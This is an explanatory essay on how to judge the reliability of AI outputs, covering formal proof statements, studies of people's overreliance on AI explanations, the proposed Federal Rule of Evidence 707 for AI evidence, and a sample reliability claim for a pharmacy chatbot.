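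Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose values lie between 0 and 1 whenever each of their many variables is 0 or 1. It states that at least one variable must have a substantial influence on the result. The minimum influence may depend on the polynomial's degree and on how much its value varies, but not on the number of variables. If someone had left out that last condition when translating the conjecture into Lean, the statement would have been easy to prove, because the variables' influences add up to at least the total variation, so at least one influence must be no smaller than that variation divided by the number of variables. Lean would have accepted the proof, and the real conjecture would still have been open.

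Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. The kernel cannot do this, but it is usually far less work than checking the proof. The task is harder for the two medicines because there is no agreed formal statement of "safe together". A program could prove that a database lists no interaction between them, but not that the database is complete or that it covers people with the user's kidney function.

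### Whether people check at the right times

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. Across five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The researchers varied how hard the mazes were, how easily participants could follow the AI's explanations and how much they could earn. Participants agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often when checking took less effort or a right answer paid more.

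So people respond to c and L roughly as the checking rule recommends, at least in mazes. They are much worse at judging p, as Steyvers and colleagues found when they asked people to judge models' answers from the explanations. Suppose one answer in five is wrong and someone checks the fifth of the answers they trust least. If their trust in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, the scores from those experiments imply that they would catch about 29% of the errors, compared with 20% if they chose answers at random. They would catch about 47% if they used the models' computed confidence instead.

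Zhao cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which participants overlooked some of the models' errors, especially on difficult questions. Models tend to make the most errors on these questions, and people most need help with them.

A convenient check can also mislead. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 people judge whether claims were true, using either search results or a language model's explanation. People using the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall as those using search results, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced this problem but did not make people significantly more accurate than search results did. A model's explanation is quick to read, but it is not an independent check, because the mistake that produced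 a wrong answer can also produce a convincing argument for it.

People can err in the other direction too. Schmidt and Blatt mention automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it even when it is good. Like Steyvers and Kumar (2024), they trace both to people's incomplete or distorted ideas of how AI systems work. These experiments used older or simulated models, so they are poor evidence of how often people are misled today. They still suggest that telling people to check important answers is inadequate, because people also need to know which kinds of answer are most often wrong.

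### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Jurors cannot check an expert's claims with outside sources during a trial, so a court has to decide for them whether the testimony is reliable enough to consider. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party that calls an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the jury, and that it rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. If the expert relied on an AI system, the judge also considers the system's reliability.

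The rule does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. A technician might run a face-recognition program and report the match without knowing how the program works. In Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No existing rule squarely prevents this testimony. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such evidence to the same standards as expert testimony.

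The proposal has stalled, and as of December 2026 Rule 707 is still only a draft. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules invited public comments on it from August 2025 to February 2026. In May, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, reported in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the committee had revised the draft but decided not to move it forward until technology experts had examined it in the autumn. The revised version would also need another round of public comment. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes the committee's October 15 meeting in Boston, which opened with a panel on faked recordings and images. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes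 officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

The revised draft is still a useful example of how an institution might set a bar. Ordinarily, a party would need an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies that show a low error rate. An accompanying note lists what judges would usually consider, including:

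- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
- whether someone can reproduce or audit the output

Under the draft, if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence. But the party offering it could still get it admitted by having an expert describe the system's training and show, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low. The draft thus requires an explanation by default, as Durán's opponents do, but accepts good test results instead, as Durán would.

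The note gives no figure for a "low" error rate. The checking rule suggests that no single figure would suit every case, since a wrong face match could send someone to prison while a wrong sales forecast might only change the damages in a contract dispute.

### Objections to the rule

The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). This objection holds only if judges apply those rules when there is no expert, and Furman reports that the committee thinks Rule 702 does not clearly apply then. A few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

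Most of the comments criticised the original draft's term "machine-generated" as too broad. The revised draft uses "artificial intelligence" instead, but defines it as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That still seems to include a lot of ordinary forecasting software.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) warned that the rule might encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, and other critics feared that it would invite them to use AI without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this". The revised draft addresses this worry by ordinarily requiring an expert, but that strengthens another objection. Above the Law reports that at a hearing in January, lawyers for both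 plaintiffs and companies feared that the rule would lead to more expert testimony, and the plaintiffs' lawyers worried about the cost. A defendant who could disprove a false match only with an AI system's help might be unable to afford the expert.

The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the College, too, endorsed the rule because AI outputs often function like expert testimony.

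Bellin would treat AI statements as hearsay instead. Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, with many exceptions for statements that judges have good reason to admit. Bellin would extend both the ban and the exceptions to what an AI system "told" a witness. The committee thought the hearsay rule unlikely to apply, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The disagreement resembles the earlier one about whether a chatbot is an instrument or an informant, since under Rule 707 judges would assess an AI system much as they assess an expert's method, while Bellin would have them treat it more like an absent witness. Bellin's approach fits a chatbot's casual remark to a police officer well. For a program that produces thousands of similar outputs, however, error rates are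 the most useful evidence available, and Rule 707 makes them more central to the judge's decision.

### What a usable reliability claim must state

A judge or the user with the two medicines can make little use of "95% accurate" without knowing what the figure covers. Zhao proposes a written record for each reliability claim, detailed enough that independent assessors could reconstruct the same claim and trace the evidence for it.

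The version must include the language model and everything else that affects the answers, such as the assistant's standing instructions and any database it searches. The record must also state the operational profile, meaning who the users are, what they ask and under what conditions, because the error rate depends on it. It must define an error and identify who decides whether one has occurred. Zhao would record the version of the marking scheme separately, since a change in marking can alter the measured error rate even if the system hasn't changed.

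Here is such a claim for the assistant, with imaginary results from the pharmacy chain's test:

| What the claim must state | The claim for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 4.1, with the instructions and drug database it used during the test |
| Users | Adult customers of the chain who have no medical training |
| Types of question | Whether two medicines that the chain sells are safe together; not questions about doses, pregnancy, kidney or liver disease, or three or more medicines |
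| Conditions | Customers type in English, in their own words, in the chain's app |
| What counts as an error | The assistant says "safe together", but two pharmacists using current official guidance find a harmful interaction |
| Error rate | 10 of 9,320 reassurances were wrong, or 0.11% (95% interval 0.06% to 0.20%); the assistant missed 10 of 200 harmful pairs, or 5% (2.7% to 9.0%) |
| Assumptions | 2% of the pairs that customers ask about interact, and errors are independent |
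| What would void it | A change to the model, instructions or database; a new official warning about either medicine; a marked change in who asks or what they ask; a monthly sample of real answers with clearly more errors; or the passing of a year |

A customer can use the first error rate to judge how far to believe a reassurance, and the chain can use the second to see how many harmful pairs the assistant lets through.

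Having pharmacists mark 10,000 answers at $20 each would cost $200,000. The chain could get nearly the same information for about $14,000 by testing 200 harmful pairs and 500 harmless ones and weighting the results by how often customers ask about each kind. Almost all the uncertainty about wrong reassurances comes from the harmful pairs, so testing thousands of harmless ones would add little.

If the claim covers a customer's question, the customer can use its error rate in the checking rule, along with their own estimate of the harm. The chain never tested the assistant on people with kidney disease, so they can't use that error rate and should ring the pharmacist.
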